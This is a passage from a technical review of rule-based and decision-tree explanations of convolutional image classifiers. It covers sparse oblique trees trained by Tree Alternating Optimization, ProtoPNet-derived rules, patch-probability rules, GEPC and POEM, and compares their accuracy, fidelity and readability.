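0.5 · crowd + 0.3 · car − 0.4 · tree ≥ 0

and an on-or-off rule for the same features uses thresholds of 2 for crowd, 2 for car and 5 for tree. Three invented photographs give these results:

| Photograph | Crowd | Car | Tree | On or off | Weighted sum | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| busy street lined with trees | 8 | 1 | 6 | on, off, on | 4 + 0.3 − 2.4 = 1.9 | street |
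| forest road with hikers | 3 | 0 | 9 | on, off, on | 1.5 + 0 − 3.6 = −2.1 | forest road |
| quiet street with parked cars | 0 | 9 | 6 | off, on, on | 0 + 2.7 − 2.4 = 0.3 | street |

The first two photographs have the same states, so every on-or-off rule with these thresholds must put them in the same class. The weighted split separates them because the crowd is large in one and small in the other.

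Each feature in Hada's trees is a single position in a filter's output, whereas ERIC's rules use whole filters. The VGG16 network in the experiments takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, and its last convolutional layer has 512 filters with 4 by 4 positions each after pooling, which gives 8,192 features. A weight therefore applies to a pattern in one part of the image, and the same pattern elsewhere can have a different weight.

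To imitate the classifier part, the tree should learn from the network's own predictions. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán do this in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*. Hada and colleagues instead used the correct labels, which they consider equivalent because their network misclassified only 0.2 percent of the training images.

### Tree Alternating Optimization

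The algorithms behind ERIC's trees and other common ones choose one split at a time, from the top down, and never go back to change it. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018), in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees*, introduced an algorithm that starts from a complete tree and keeps improving all of its splits. Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO) minimises

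E = Σ L(yₙ, T(zₙ)) + λ Σ ‖wᵢ‖₁

The first sum is the classification error over the training images. The second adds up the absolute sizes of all the weights in the tree, and λ controls how much they count. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a tree of fixed depth and random weights. For VGG16, Hada and colleagues used a depth of 6, which gives 127 nodes.
2. Begin at the deepest level. Give each leaf the most common class among the training images that reach it.
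3. For each split, send every image that reaches it down both sides. If only one side leads to the correct class, that side is the image's target.
4. Fit new weights for the split, using logistic regression to send as many images as possible to their targets. The penalty sets most weights to zero.
5. Move up one level and repeat until the root is done, then start again from the bottom. Hada and colleagues did this 40 times.
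6. Delete splits whose weights are all zero and branches that no image reaches.

For example, if the left side of a split would label a photograph of a husky "husky" and the right side would label it "wolf", the photograph's target is left. If neither side would label it "husky", the photograph has no influence on this split. Splits at the same level can be improved in parallel because no image reaches more than one of them. Finding the best weights for even one split is computationally intractable in general, and logistic regression only approximates them. The objective still falls steadily if the algorithm accepts only changes that improve it.

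### Accuracy and size

Hada and colleagues trained VGG16 and the trees on 16 ImageNet classes, with 1,000 training and 200 test images per class. They compared trees for several values of λ with CART, a standard algorithm that uses one feature per split.

| Classifier | Training error | Test error | Features used | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16's own layers | 0.2% | 6.79% | 8,192 | – |
| TAO, λ = 0.01 | 0% | 7.63% | 4,423 | 51 |
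| TAO, λ = 1 | 0% | 7.91% | 1,366 | 39 |
| TAO, λ = 33 | 1.79% | 9.56% | 408 | 31 |
| CART | 1.97% | 21.24% | 619 | 1,381 |

With λ = 1, the tree is about 1 point less accurate than the network and ignores 83 percent of the features. Hada and colleagues show the tree's agreement with the network in a coloured grid, where it looks nearly perfect, but they do not report fidelity as a number. Given the two test errors, agreement could be anywhere from 85.3 to 98.9 percent.

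CART does poorly on these activations mainly because each split uses only one feature. The better training algorithm, TAO, could account for part of the difference, but Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán found that the weighted sums matter more. They used LeNet-5, a small network, on Fashion-MNIST, the clothing images from the FEB-RE experiments. With one feature per split, TAO had a test error of 21.8 percent, only slightly better than CART's 23.4 percent, and needed 4,400 nodes. With weighted sums, its error was 11.7 percent and the tree had 12 leaves.

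The tree also relies heavily on features the network has already extracted. On handwritten digits, Hada's 27-node tree had an error of 1.67 percent, compared with 0.61 percent for the full network. An earlier TAO tree that used the pixels directly had 75 nodes and an error of 5.69 percent.

With λ = 33, the VGG16 tree has exactly one leaf for each class. One branch contains warplanes, airliners, school buses, fire engines and sports cars. Another contains ships, speedboats, killer whales, coral reefs and bald eagles. A third contains land animals, and goldfish have their own branch. Hada and colleagues suggest that the tree groups classes by their usual background. They also suggest that the network might misclassify an eagle standing on a road, but they did not test such a photograph. The first branch could just as well group vehicles by shape, but the grouping of bald eagles with ships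 is harder to explain without the background.

### Where the penalty falls

With the original penalty, splits near the root use more features than splits near the leaves. The reason is that the classification error at a split is a sum over all the images that reach it, while the penalty does not depend on their number. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán multiply the penalty at each split by Nᵅ, where N is the number of images that reach the split and α is a new setting. Relative to the average error per image, the strength of the penalty is then

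λ′ = λ · N^(α−1)

In the original version, where α = 0, setting λ = 100 gives a λ′ of 0.0017 at a root with 60,000 images and 0.017 at a split with 6,000, so the penalty is ten times weaker at the root. The penalty is the same at every split when α = 1 and strongest at the root when α is above 1.

In one tree with α = −0.25, the root used 341 of the network's 400 activations. In the most accurate tree, which had α = 1, it used 122. That tree has 1,298 nonzero parameters in total, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaces, and its error is only about 1 point higher. Some of its splits are much simpler than others:

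| Classes separated | Activations used, of 400 |
|---|---|
| coats from shirts | 193 |
| sandals from sneakers and bags | 148 |
| most shoes and bags from other clothing (the root) | 122 |
| dresses from pullovers | 87 |
| trousers from tops | 51 |
| sneakers from bags | 32 |

Coats and shirts look alike, which may be why the tree needs so many activations to separate them. The last split is easier than it sounds because earlier splits have already sent most bags down other branches. Only 359 training images reach its leaf for bags.

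### Forcing and preventing a class

As with the chest X-ray rules, high fidelity does not prove that the tree and the network rely on the same features. Hada and colleagues therefore changed the activations that the tree selected and used the network's original layers to classify the result.

The signs of the weights determine which activations to change. Activations in VGG16 are never negative, so if the constant b is zero, setting every activation with a negative weight to zero makes the sum at least zero, and the image goes right. Setting every activation with a positive weight to zero sends it left. In the street example, removing the tree activation changes the hikers' sum from −2.1 to 1.5, so the decision tree classifies the photograph as a street. Removing crowd and car instead gives the busy street a sum of −2.4, so it is classified as a forest road. Hada and colleagues also add small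 positive values to the activations that favour the desired side, to move the sum away from zero.

They force a class by following the path from the root to the class's leaf and removing every activation that could lead an image off that path. To prevent a class, they divert images only at the last split before its leaf. These changes are guaranteed to work in the tree if the constants are zero, but they work in the network only if its own layers depend on the same activations. The table gives the results for VGG16.

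| Test | Result in the original network |
|---|---|
| Keep only the 1,366 features that the tree uses | The classifications stay almost the same. |
| Force all images into one class | The test works for all 16 classes. |
| Prevent one class | Most images move to other classes, but some keep their class. |
| Turn one class into its neighbour in the tree | Most images change as intended, and a few go to a third class. |

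The last test covered three pairs of classes in both directions: airliners and warplanes, fire engines and school buses, and container ships and speedboats. Hada and colleagues ran all the tests on the full training and test sets and got slightly better results on the training images. Each change depended critically on only about 200 of the 8,192 features, or about 40 of 800 in the network for handwritten digits. Small groups of activations therefore control the choice of a class, though the paper shows the results only as coloured grids, without success rates.

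This evidence is stronger than fidelity or accuracy because a classifier can predict the right classes fairly well without identifying the features that control them in the network. Hada and colleagues trained a single sparse linear classifier, which has one weighted sum per class, on the same features. Its test error was 9.84 percent, only about 2 points above the tree's. But when they used its weights to choose which activations to change, they could not make the network predict any of the 16 classes.

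They also checked whether the tree's penalty had caused the small groups. They mixed all the activations with a reversible transformation, which preserves the information but spreads it over all 8,192 numbers. The tree then used every feature with λ = 1 and 335 features with λ = 45, though in the second case its error rose to 11.34 percent. The concentration of evidence in a few activations therefore comes from the trained network. Five different random starting trees gave similar results.

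The tests do not show that the network used these activations to classify any particular photograph. Forcing a class removes evidence against it and can add evidence for it, and the added values may be large. In an illustration from Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov's 2024 workshop version of *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, the average activations of the feature groups are below about 0.3 for the original photograph and above 1.1 after the change that forces "Siberian husky". Such activations may never occur with real images, and there are no results for removing evidence alone.

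The assumption about the constants is also not always true. In the workshop paper's tree with one leaf per class, two of the 15 splits have constants of −1.07 and −0.61, although the caption gives them all as zero. At the first, removing the negative evidence is not enough to send an image to the right, because the positive evidence must still add up to 1.07. The tests used the larger 39-node tree and checked the outcome in the network itself, so an error in the assumption would have shown up as a failed test.

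Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán repeated this kind of test on the clothing network. They chose splits from several trees and, for each split, kept the activations that lead to it or have weights at it. The original network then recognised only some of the classes, mainly those below the chosen split.

### Editing a bag that looks like a shoe

Changing activations requires access to the network, and nobody can tell from a photograph which activations to change. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore traced each activation back to the known square of pixels it depends on. For a given split, they added up these squares, scaling each by the size of its activation's weight, to map the parts of the image the split uses.

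The map for the split between sneakers and bags is strongest at the top left, where a bag usually has a corner and a sneaker has empty space above its toe. The split between trousers and tops relies on the middle of the image, where trousers have a gap between the legs. These maps show where the evidence is but not what pattern the activations detect. They are easy to read because every item is centred and in a standard orientation.

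The network and the tree both misclassified one bag as a sneaker. The bag had an unusual shape and lacked the corner at the top left. When Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán drew a small corner where the squares for the strongest positive and negative weights overlapped, both classified the image as a bag.

This test uses an image that a person can inspect, so it avoids the unnatural activations of the earlier tests. It also starts with an explanation of a particular mistake and shows that acting on the explanation corrects the mistake. But this is only one example, and a small change can alter the classification of any image close to the boundary between two classes. Adding a mark of the same size elsewhere would have shown whether the corner mattered or whether almost any change would have corrected the mistake.

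### What a weighted condition costs the reader

The small number of nodes in the clothing tree can make it look easier to read than it is. To explain why an image is a sneaker, the tree uses four splits with 122, 143, 148 and 32 weights, for a total of 445 terms, some of which refer to the same activation. If each nonzero weight counted as a condition, the whole tree would have almost 1,300 conditions, more than any of the rule sets from ERIC or NeSyFOLD.

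The terms also have no names. Each refers to a filter at a single position, and Hada and colleagues leave open what their groups of features represent. Even if the terms had names, a reader could not check a split by looking at the photograph. In the street example, a person can see parked cars and trees, but not whether the sum is 0.3 or −0.3, because that depends on the exact activations.

*ConceptTree* (2026), a study of robot decision-making, compares a decision tree with a sparse linear classifier that uses the same concepts. It finds that the linear classifier spreads its evidence over many weights and gives no short chain of reasoning, even when most weights are zero. A sparse oblique tree does give a short chain, with at most six splits for VGG16, but each split is itself a linear classifier with the same weakness.

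The decision tree in *Generating Human-Interpretable Rules from Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pears and Sharma, 2025) uses graded measurements but tests only one at each split. Pears and Sharma retrain the last layers of VGG16 until only two or three of its 512 feature maps are active, then measure the size and shape of the brightest region in each map. One of their rules for photographs of cats and dogs is "if face aspect ratio is above 0.644, the class is 'dog'". The tree was 87.6 percent accurate, compared with 93.1 percent for the network.

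These rules are much easier to read than a sum of 32 activations, but their simplicity can be misleading. Pears and Sharma's first rule classifies every animal with a lower ratio as a cat, and their second classifies those with a large face area as dogs. Calling the region a "face" is also an interpretation, because the measurement is of a box around the filter's brightest region, which may not follow the outline of the animal's face.

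## Rules about image patches and named parts

Other methods build conditions from patches cut from training photographs, squares at fixed places in the image, or named objects and parts, such as beaks. Readers can see what these conditions mean without studying a filter.

### Comparing an image with patches from other photographs

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, a convolutional network that compares regions of an image with prototypes, which are patches from training photographs. They trained it to recognise 200 species of birds. The convolutional layers of a network such as VGG16, followed by two small extra layers, turn a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions with a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each. A prototype is a list of the same length. For every position, ProtoPNet calculates the squared distance d² between the two lists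 and converts it into a similarity:

similarity = ln( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) )

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the lists are identical. The highest similarity in the grid is the prototype's score, so a bird's head can match a head prototype wherever it appears in the photograph. In Chen and colleagues' example, a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.954 on a prototype of its own species' head and 1.447 on a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

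Each species has ten prototypes, and the last layer computes the class scores as weighted sums of the prototypes' scores. Training has three stages:

1. Train the convolutional layers and the prototypes together. Two penalties supplement the classification error. One pulls at least one region of each image towards a prototype of the correct class, and the other pushes regions away from the prototypes of other classes. The last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a class's own prototypes and −0.5 for all others.
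2. Replace each prototype with the nearest region from a training image of the same class.
3. Train the weights of the last layer.

With the first-stage weights, the head in the example would add 3.954 to the score for "clay-coloured sparrow" and subtract 1.977 from the score for every other species. The second stage makes the prototypes visible by setting each one equal to a region of a real photograph. Chen and colleagues report accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks with the same convolutional layers.

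*This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The third reason is the weakest. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net, a related model, often encounter prototypes whose best-matching patches show different things. The patches also look smaller than the area the network compares. In VGG16, each position in the grid depends on most of the photograph, so a match with a picture of a head may depend partly on the bird's wings or the branch below it.

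### From prototypes to rules

ProtoPNet explains one photograph at a time, by showing the patches that influenced its class score most. To get a global explanation, Parise and Mac Namee (2025), in *Global Interpretability for ProtoPNet Using Rule-Based Explanations*, classify each prototype as present or absent and learn rules from the result. They multiply a prototype's similarity by its weight in the last layer, with negative weights set to zero, and pass the product s through a gate:

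p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s + G)/T))

G is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, and T, the temperature, controls how sharply p changes from 0 to 1. The prototype counts as present if p is at least 0.5.

The temperature has no effect on this final decision, because p reaches 0.5 exactly when s + G reaches 0. The random noise G has a large effect, making a prototype with s = 0 count as present in 63 percent of draws. If Parise and Mac Namee used ProtoPNet's own similarities, which are always positive, every prototype would count as present without the noise. They don't say whether they remove the noise or shift the scores before learning the rules, so it is unclear how closely a region must resemble a prototype to count as a match.

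The rule learner is adapted from RIPPER, a 1995 algorithm that adds conditions to a rule to exclude images of other classes, then deletes conditions that do not help on held-out images. Parise and Mac Namee penalise conditions about other classes' prototypes, and when a class has no rule, they write a fallback rule from the most frequently active prototypes. They also merge single-condition rules for the same class by joining the conditions with "and". This can reduce coverage, although they describe it as preserving coverage, because the merged rule requires an image to contain all the prototypes when any one of them was enough before.

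They tested the method on ten randomly chosen bird species. They trained the network on 300 photographs, which they expanded to 1,794 by adding flipped and distorted copies. They used another 280 photographs for the rules, 70 percent to learn them and 30 percent to test them.

| | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of ProtoPNet | 85.13% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 71.60% |
| Fidelity | 70.37% |
| Number of rules | 71 |
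| Average conditions per rule | 2.42 |

The 71 rules have about 172 conditions in total and are 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. That is a lot of rules to derive from about 196 photographs, fewer than three photographs per rule. The two percentages for the rules are consistent with 58 and 57 of the 81 test images, so each has a margin of error of about 10 points.

One rule classifies a bird as a black-billed cuckoo if prototypes 77 and 78 are present and prototype 22 is absent. Parise and Mac Namee print the three patches beside the rule and describe them as plumage patterns. A reader can see the plumage but cannot tell whether the network compared its colour, its texture or the shape of the feathers.

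Newer work builds prototype rules without retraining the network. *From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules* (2026) derives them from the fixed features of a large model for gastrointestinal images. Its rules are fuzzy, meaning a condition can hold to a degree, so a prototype need not be classed as either present or absent.

### Scoring every small square

A prototype can match anywhere in an image. Boutay, Leblanc and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining CNN Classifications Using Small Patches*, instead write conditions about squares at fixed positions. For MNIST digits, the method has five steps:

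1. Cut each image into overlapping squares of 7 by 7 pixels, moving one pixel at a time. An image of 28 by 28 pixels gives 22 × 22 = 484 squares.
2. Train a small fully connected network to predict the digit from a single square and its position.
3. Record this network's ten class probabilities for every square, which makes 4,840 numbers per image, and add the 784 pixels.
4. Train a larger network on these 5,624 numbers. One branch is a VGG16 that processes the pixels, and the other is a small convolutional network that processes the probabilities.
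5. Extract rules that predict the larger network's answer from the 5,624 numbers.

The first layer of the larger network rounds each number to one of a limited set of levels, so the rules only need thresholds between those levels. For each training image, the algorithm builds a rule by repeatedly adding the condition that raises fidelity the most, until the rule agrees with the network on every training image it covers. It then ranks the rules by how many images they cover and keeps rules from the top of the ranking until they cover every training image.

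Boutay and colleagues used the same steps for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For FER2013, a collection of faces with seven expressions, they merged six of the expressions into "not happy", enlarged the squares to 8 by 8 pixels and trained a separate VGG16 for each of the two classes. The results come from a single run on each collection:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | FER2013 |
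|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the small network on squares | 51.23% | 33.47% | 75.29% |
| Accuracy of the larger network | 99.61% | 92.65% | 92.46% |
| Accuracy of the rules | 98.82% | 72.79% | 86.21% |
| Fidelity | 99.05% | 76.55% | 91.49% |
| Test images that no rule covers | 2.13% | 24.42% | 16.01% |
| Number of rules | 1,825 | 22,233 | 7,277 |
| Average conditions per rule | 3.18 | 3.98 | 3.75 |
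| Average training images per rule | 473 | 6.2 | 23.4 |

The fidelity figures count an image that no rule covers as agreement with the network. Among covered images, fidelity is 99.0 percent on MNIST, 89.9 percent on FER2013 and 69.0 percent on CIFAR-10. The rules can also contradict one another. On average, a CIFAR-10 image satisfies 1.96 rules that match the network's answer and 0.94 that do not.

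Individual rules are short, but the CIFAR-10 rule set has about 88,000 conditions, too many for anyone to read. Boutay and colleagues say the set is so large because every rule must agree perfectly with the network on the training images, and the rules together must cover all of them. Both requirements are easier to meet when the images look alike. MNIST digits are centred and similar in size, so a condition about one square applies to hundreds of them. A cat in CIFAR-10 can face either way and appear at any size or place, so a square that contains an ear in one photograph may contain grass in another, and the cats need many separate rules. The number of classes matters less. FER2013 has only two classes but needs four times as many rules as MNIST, which has ten.

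The best rules are easy to follow. One rule for the digit 0 has four conditions. Three are about squares, and the first of these requires a probability of more than 67.65 percent for "0". The fourth requires one particular pixel to be dark. The rule covers 3,362 training images and makes no mistakes on the training or test set. A rule for 9 has three conditions about squares around the loop. An 8 could satisfy all three, so a fourth condition requires a low probability of "8" near the bottom, where the two digits differ.

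The rules for photographs are harder to interpret. One rule for "truck" has a condition on the probability of "frog" in a square at the front of the truck, which Boutay and colleagues attribute to the brown, grey and blue colours there. Another condition concerns "ship", perhaps because the edge between the truck and its wheels resembles a waterline. The rule covers seven training images. A reader can see the squares, but the probabilities come from a network that classifies about a third of CIFAR-10 squares correctly, and the rule doesn't explain why the network associates part of a truck with "frog".

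It is also uncertain how much the larger network relies on these probabilities. A VGG16 trained on the images alone was about as accurate on all three collections (99.56, 92.87 and 92.89 percent). The VGG16 branch could therefore largely determine the network's answers on digits and photographs, while the probabilities in the rules merely correlate with them. Boutay and colleagues do not test this by switching off either branch.

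The method needs a lot of computation for such small images. On CIFAR-10, training on squares took about 27 hours on one GPU, and extracting the rules took 52 hours on 48 CPUs. When no rule covers a new image, the algorithm can build one, but that rule is a local explanation for that image.

### Regions that are enough for a decision

Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, leave the network unchanged and test which parts of a photograph its classification depends on. Their method, GEPC, looks for minimal sufficient explanations. A set of image regions is sufficient if the class score stays at 90 percent or more of its original value when everything else is blurred. In a minimal set, blurring any one of those regions as well would lower the score below 90 percent.

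One photograph can have several sets of parts that are each sufficient for the classifier's decision, so a part in one set may not be necessary. For example, if a bird's head and wing are sufficient together and its beak is sufficient alone, blurring the beak may not change the decision, because the head and wing remain.

The regions start as groups of neighbouring pixels with similar colours and have no names. GEPC names them as follows:

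1. People mark parts such as head, wings, tail and beak in 15 percent of the images of each class.
2. For each remaining image, the method finds a similar marked image, preferably with the animal or car at the same angle.
3. It compares the network's features at the centre of each region with those in the marked image and copies the label of the best match. Matches that shift in the same direction and by the same distance support one another, so a wing is less likely to match a tail of the same colour.

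On PartImageNet, where people have marked the parts in every image, an average of 84.28 percent of the copied labels were correct across 158 classes. If errors were independent, all three labels in a rule such as "head, wing and beak" would be correct for about 60 percent of images.

To combine the local explanations, GEPC picks the set of part names that covers the most images of a class, removes those images, and repeats. Six invented photographs of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, show the effect:

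| Photograph | Sufficient sets |
|---|---|
| 1 | head and wing |
| 2 | head and wing; beak |
| 3 | head and wing |
| 4 | head and wing; beak |
| 5 | beak; tail |
| 6 | tail |

The algorithm chooses "head and wing" first because it covers four photographs. "Tail" covers both of the remaining photographs and "beak" only one, so the global explanation is "head and wing, or tail". The beak does not appear, although it is sufficient in half of the photographs. A part missing from the rules may therefore still affect the network's classification.

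### How many images the part rules cover

Rathore and Tadepalli learned rules from 70 percent of the images in each class and measured coverage on the rest. A rule covers a test image if the parts it names match one of that image's sufficient sets. They plot coverage for a few classes each from ImageNet, CUB200 (the bird dataset that Chen and colleagues used) and Stanford Cars. Rathore's project page, *GEPC* (2024), reports coverage of 70 to 95 percent.

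*Beyond Local Explanations* (Vasu, Rathore and Tadepalli, 2025) reports averages over all classes for a similar method, which requires 95 percent of the original score instead of 90. It omits ImageNet and adds ADE20K, the collection of scenes with marked objects that NeSyFOLD uses to label filters.

| Images | VGG19 | ResNet101 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 98.5% | 99.3% | 97.2% |
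| CUB200 | 56.7% | 59.2% | 58.3% |
| ADE20K | 48.5% | 53.5% | 52.1% |

Cars are rigid, so the same parts are visible in many photographs. Scenes vary much more, and ADE20K has 150 labels, compared with nine each for birds and cars. One rule for kitchens, "background, cabinet and wall", covered 15 percent of the training images but only 3 percent of the test images. The averages for birds are below the project page's range, perhaps because they include every species or because the threshold is stricter.

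An explanation can have high coverage and still be long. For one model of Aston Martin, 17 rules covered every image, although Stanford Cars has only about 83 images per model. Coverage also counts only images of the class in question. If the background alone were sufficient in every photograph of a class, the single rule "background" would have full coverage, but it would also fit photographs of other classes.

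Rathore and Tadepalli warn that their rules "are not surrogate models", because the same explanation can hold for several classes. "Head, wing and beak" may be sufficient for both a bee-eater and a kite. The network distinguishes the two by the shape and colour of these parts, which the labels leave out. The rule means only that when the network classified a photograph as a bee-eater, these parts were enough for the decision. An image with the same parts may belong to another class, so fidelity in the usual sense cannot be measured.

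GEPC can also use relations between parts, such as "head above body". In an example from the paper, "head and body" covers 19 percent of images, while "head above body" covers 54 percent, because the relation also occurs in larger sets such as head, body and tail. Relations increased coverage for birds and cars but not for ImageNet. Rathore and Tadepalli removed relations with the background because they found them uninformative, and this reduced coverage. But users would want to know if a network needs the background to recognise a bird, because it may be using a shortcut.

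"Sufficient" also has a stricter meaning. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, define a minimal sufficient reason as the smallest set of input features that, when held fixed, keeps the prediction the same. By that definition, the bird's head and wing must be enough whatever fills the rest of the picture. GEPC tests only a blur, and replacing the blur with another bird's tail might change the prediction. Bassan and colleagues also criticise earlier searches for relying on inputs unlike the training data, and a sharp head in a blurred photograph may be one.

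### Patterns of objects: POEM

*POEM* (Dadvar, Golab and Srivastava, 2022), an earlier system, also connects named objects with a network's decisions, but it finds these objects through the network's filters. It labels the filters of the last convolutional layer as Bau and colleagues did, by their overlap with the concepts that a segmentation model outlines in every image. The system does this automatically and then checks the labels again in every image.

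In the 2023 paper on *POEM*, an image gets the feature "bed" only if it passes three tests:

- The segmentation model finds a bed in the image.
- A filter matched with "bed" matters to the prediction. To measure this, the system multiplies the filter's activation at each position by the gradient of the class score and keeps only values in the top 5 percent for that image.
- At least half of the area where these values are high lies on the bed.

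In NeSyFOLD and ERIC, a filter is on whenever its activation exceeds a threshold, so a "bed" filter can be on in a room without a bed. POEM's tests rule this out unless the segmentation model makes a mistake.

POEM keeps the ten concepts that are most informative about the network's predictions and searches for patterns with three rule-mining algorithms, one of which builds decision trees. For a ResNet-18 that distinguishes bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms with 92.4 percent accuracy, it found the pattern "if bed then bedroom". The pattern applied to 19 percent of the images, and the network classified 99 percent of those as bedrooms. A third of the images are bedrooms, so the pattern covers little more than half of the bedrooms. Most of the remaining bedroom images probably also show a bed, but that bed failed the second or third test. "No bed" in a POEM pattern can therefore describe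 an image in which a bed is clearly visible.

Dadvar and colleagues compared POEM with their own version of CNN2DT, an older system that labels filters using a separate collection of images. CNN2DT produced patterns about buses in living spaces and toilets in coffee shops. Some of the "toilet" images showed coffee cups, which have a similar shape. All of POEM's concepts occurred in the images, compared with 63 percent of CNN2DT's for the rooms. The important areas overlapped with the named object by an average of 67 percent for POEM and 7 percent for CNN2DT. However, POEM only accepts concepts that occur in the images and overlaps of at least 50 percent, so it was almost certain to score well on both measures.

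The patterns themselves are a fairer comparison. POEM's are shorter than CNN2DT's but predict the network's answers no better overall. When both systems used decision trees, POEM's patterns for rooms averaged 1.52 conditions, and the network gave the stated class in 91 percent of matching images. CNN2DT's patterns averaged 2.34 conditions, with 94 percent agreement. For a VGG16 that separates coffee shops from restaurants, POEM's patterns averaged 1.79 conditions with 71 percent agreement, and CNN2DT's averaged 3.25 with 70 percent.

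Exceptions to a pattern can reveal errors in the data. The rule "If shelf then coffee shop" failed for several photographs labelled as restaurants, and Dadvar and colleagues suspect that some of the labels are wrong. They also suggest masking parts of an image in future work, because gradients only estimate what matters to a prediction. GEPC's blurring is a test of this kind.

### What each method requires and guarantees

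The four methods ask for different kinds of preparation, and their rules support different conclusions about the network:

| Method | What it requires | What its rules establish |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype rules | a new network with a prototype layer | The rules matched that network on 70% of test images. |
| Patch-probability rules | a network for squares and a second one for whole images | The rules match the second network on all training images, and on 69 to 99% of the new images they cover. |
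| GEPC | part labels for 15% of the images | In the images a rule covers, the named parts alone kept at least 90% of the class score. |
| POEM | access to filters and gradients, and a segmentation model that knows the relevant objects | The network gave the stated class for a known share of the images that match a pattern. |

Only GEPC and POEM can explain a network that is already in use. Parise and Mac Namee's rules describe a ProtoPNet, and Boutay and colleagues' rules describe a network that receives patch probabilities as extra inputs. For medical images, GEPC would need experts to mark parts, and POEM would need a segmentation model trained on such images.

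To predict the network's answer for a new image, a user needs one of the first two methods or POEM, because GEPC's rules do not separate the classes. GEPC tests more directly whether the network could recognise a bird without its surroundings, because it removes them and measures the score.

In *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) aim for a stronger connection between rules and scores. Each explanation lists alternative combinations of named concepts, and an image that contains every concept in at least one combination is guaranteed a high score from the model. Researchers can check the guarantee for a single photograph by running the network on the chosen regions. For the guarantee to hold across a whole class, the labels would have to capture everything that affects the score, but the label "beak" does not specify the beak's shape.
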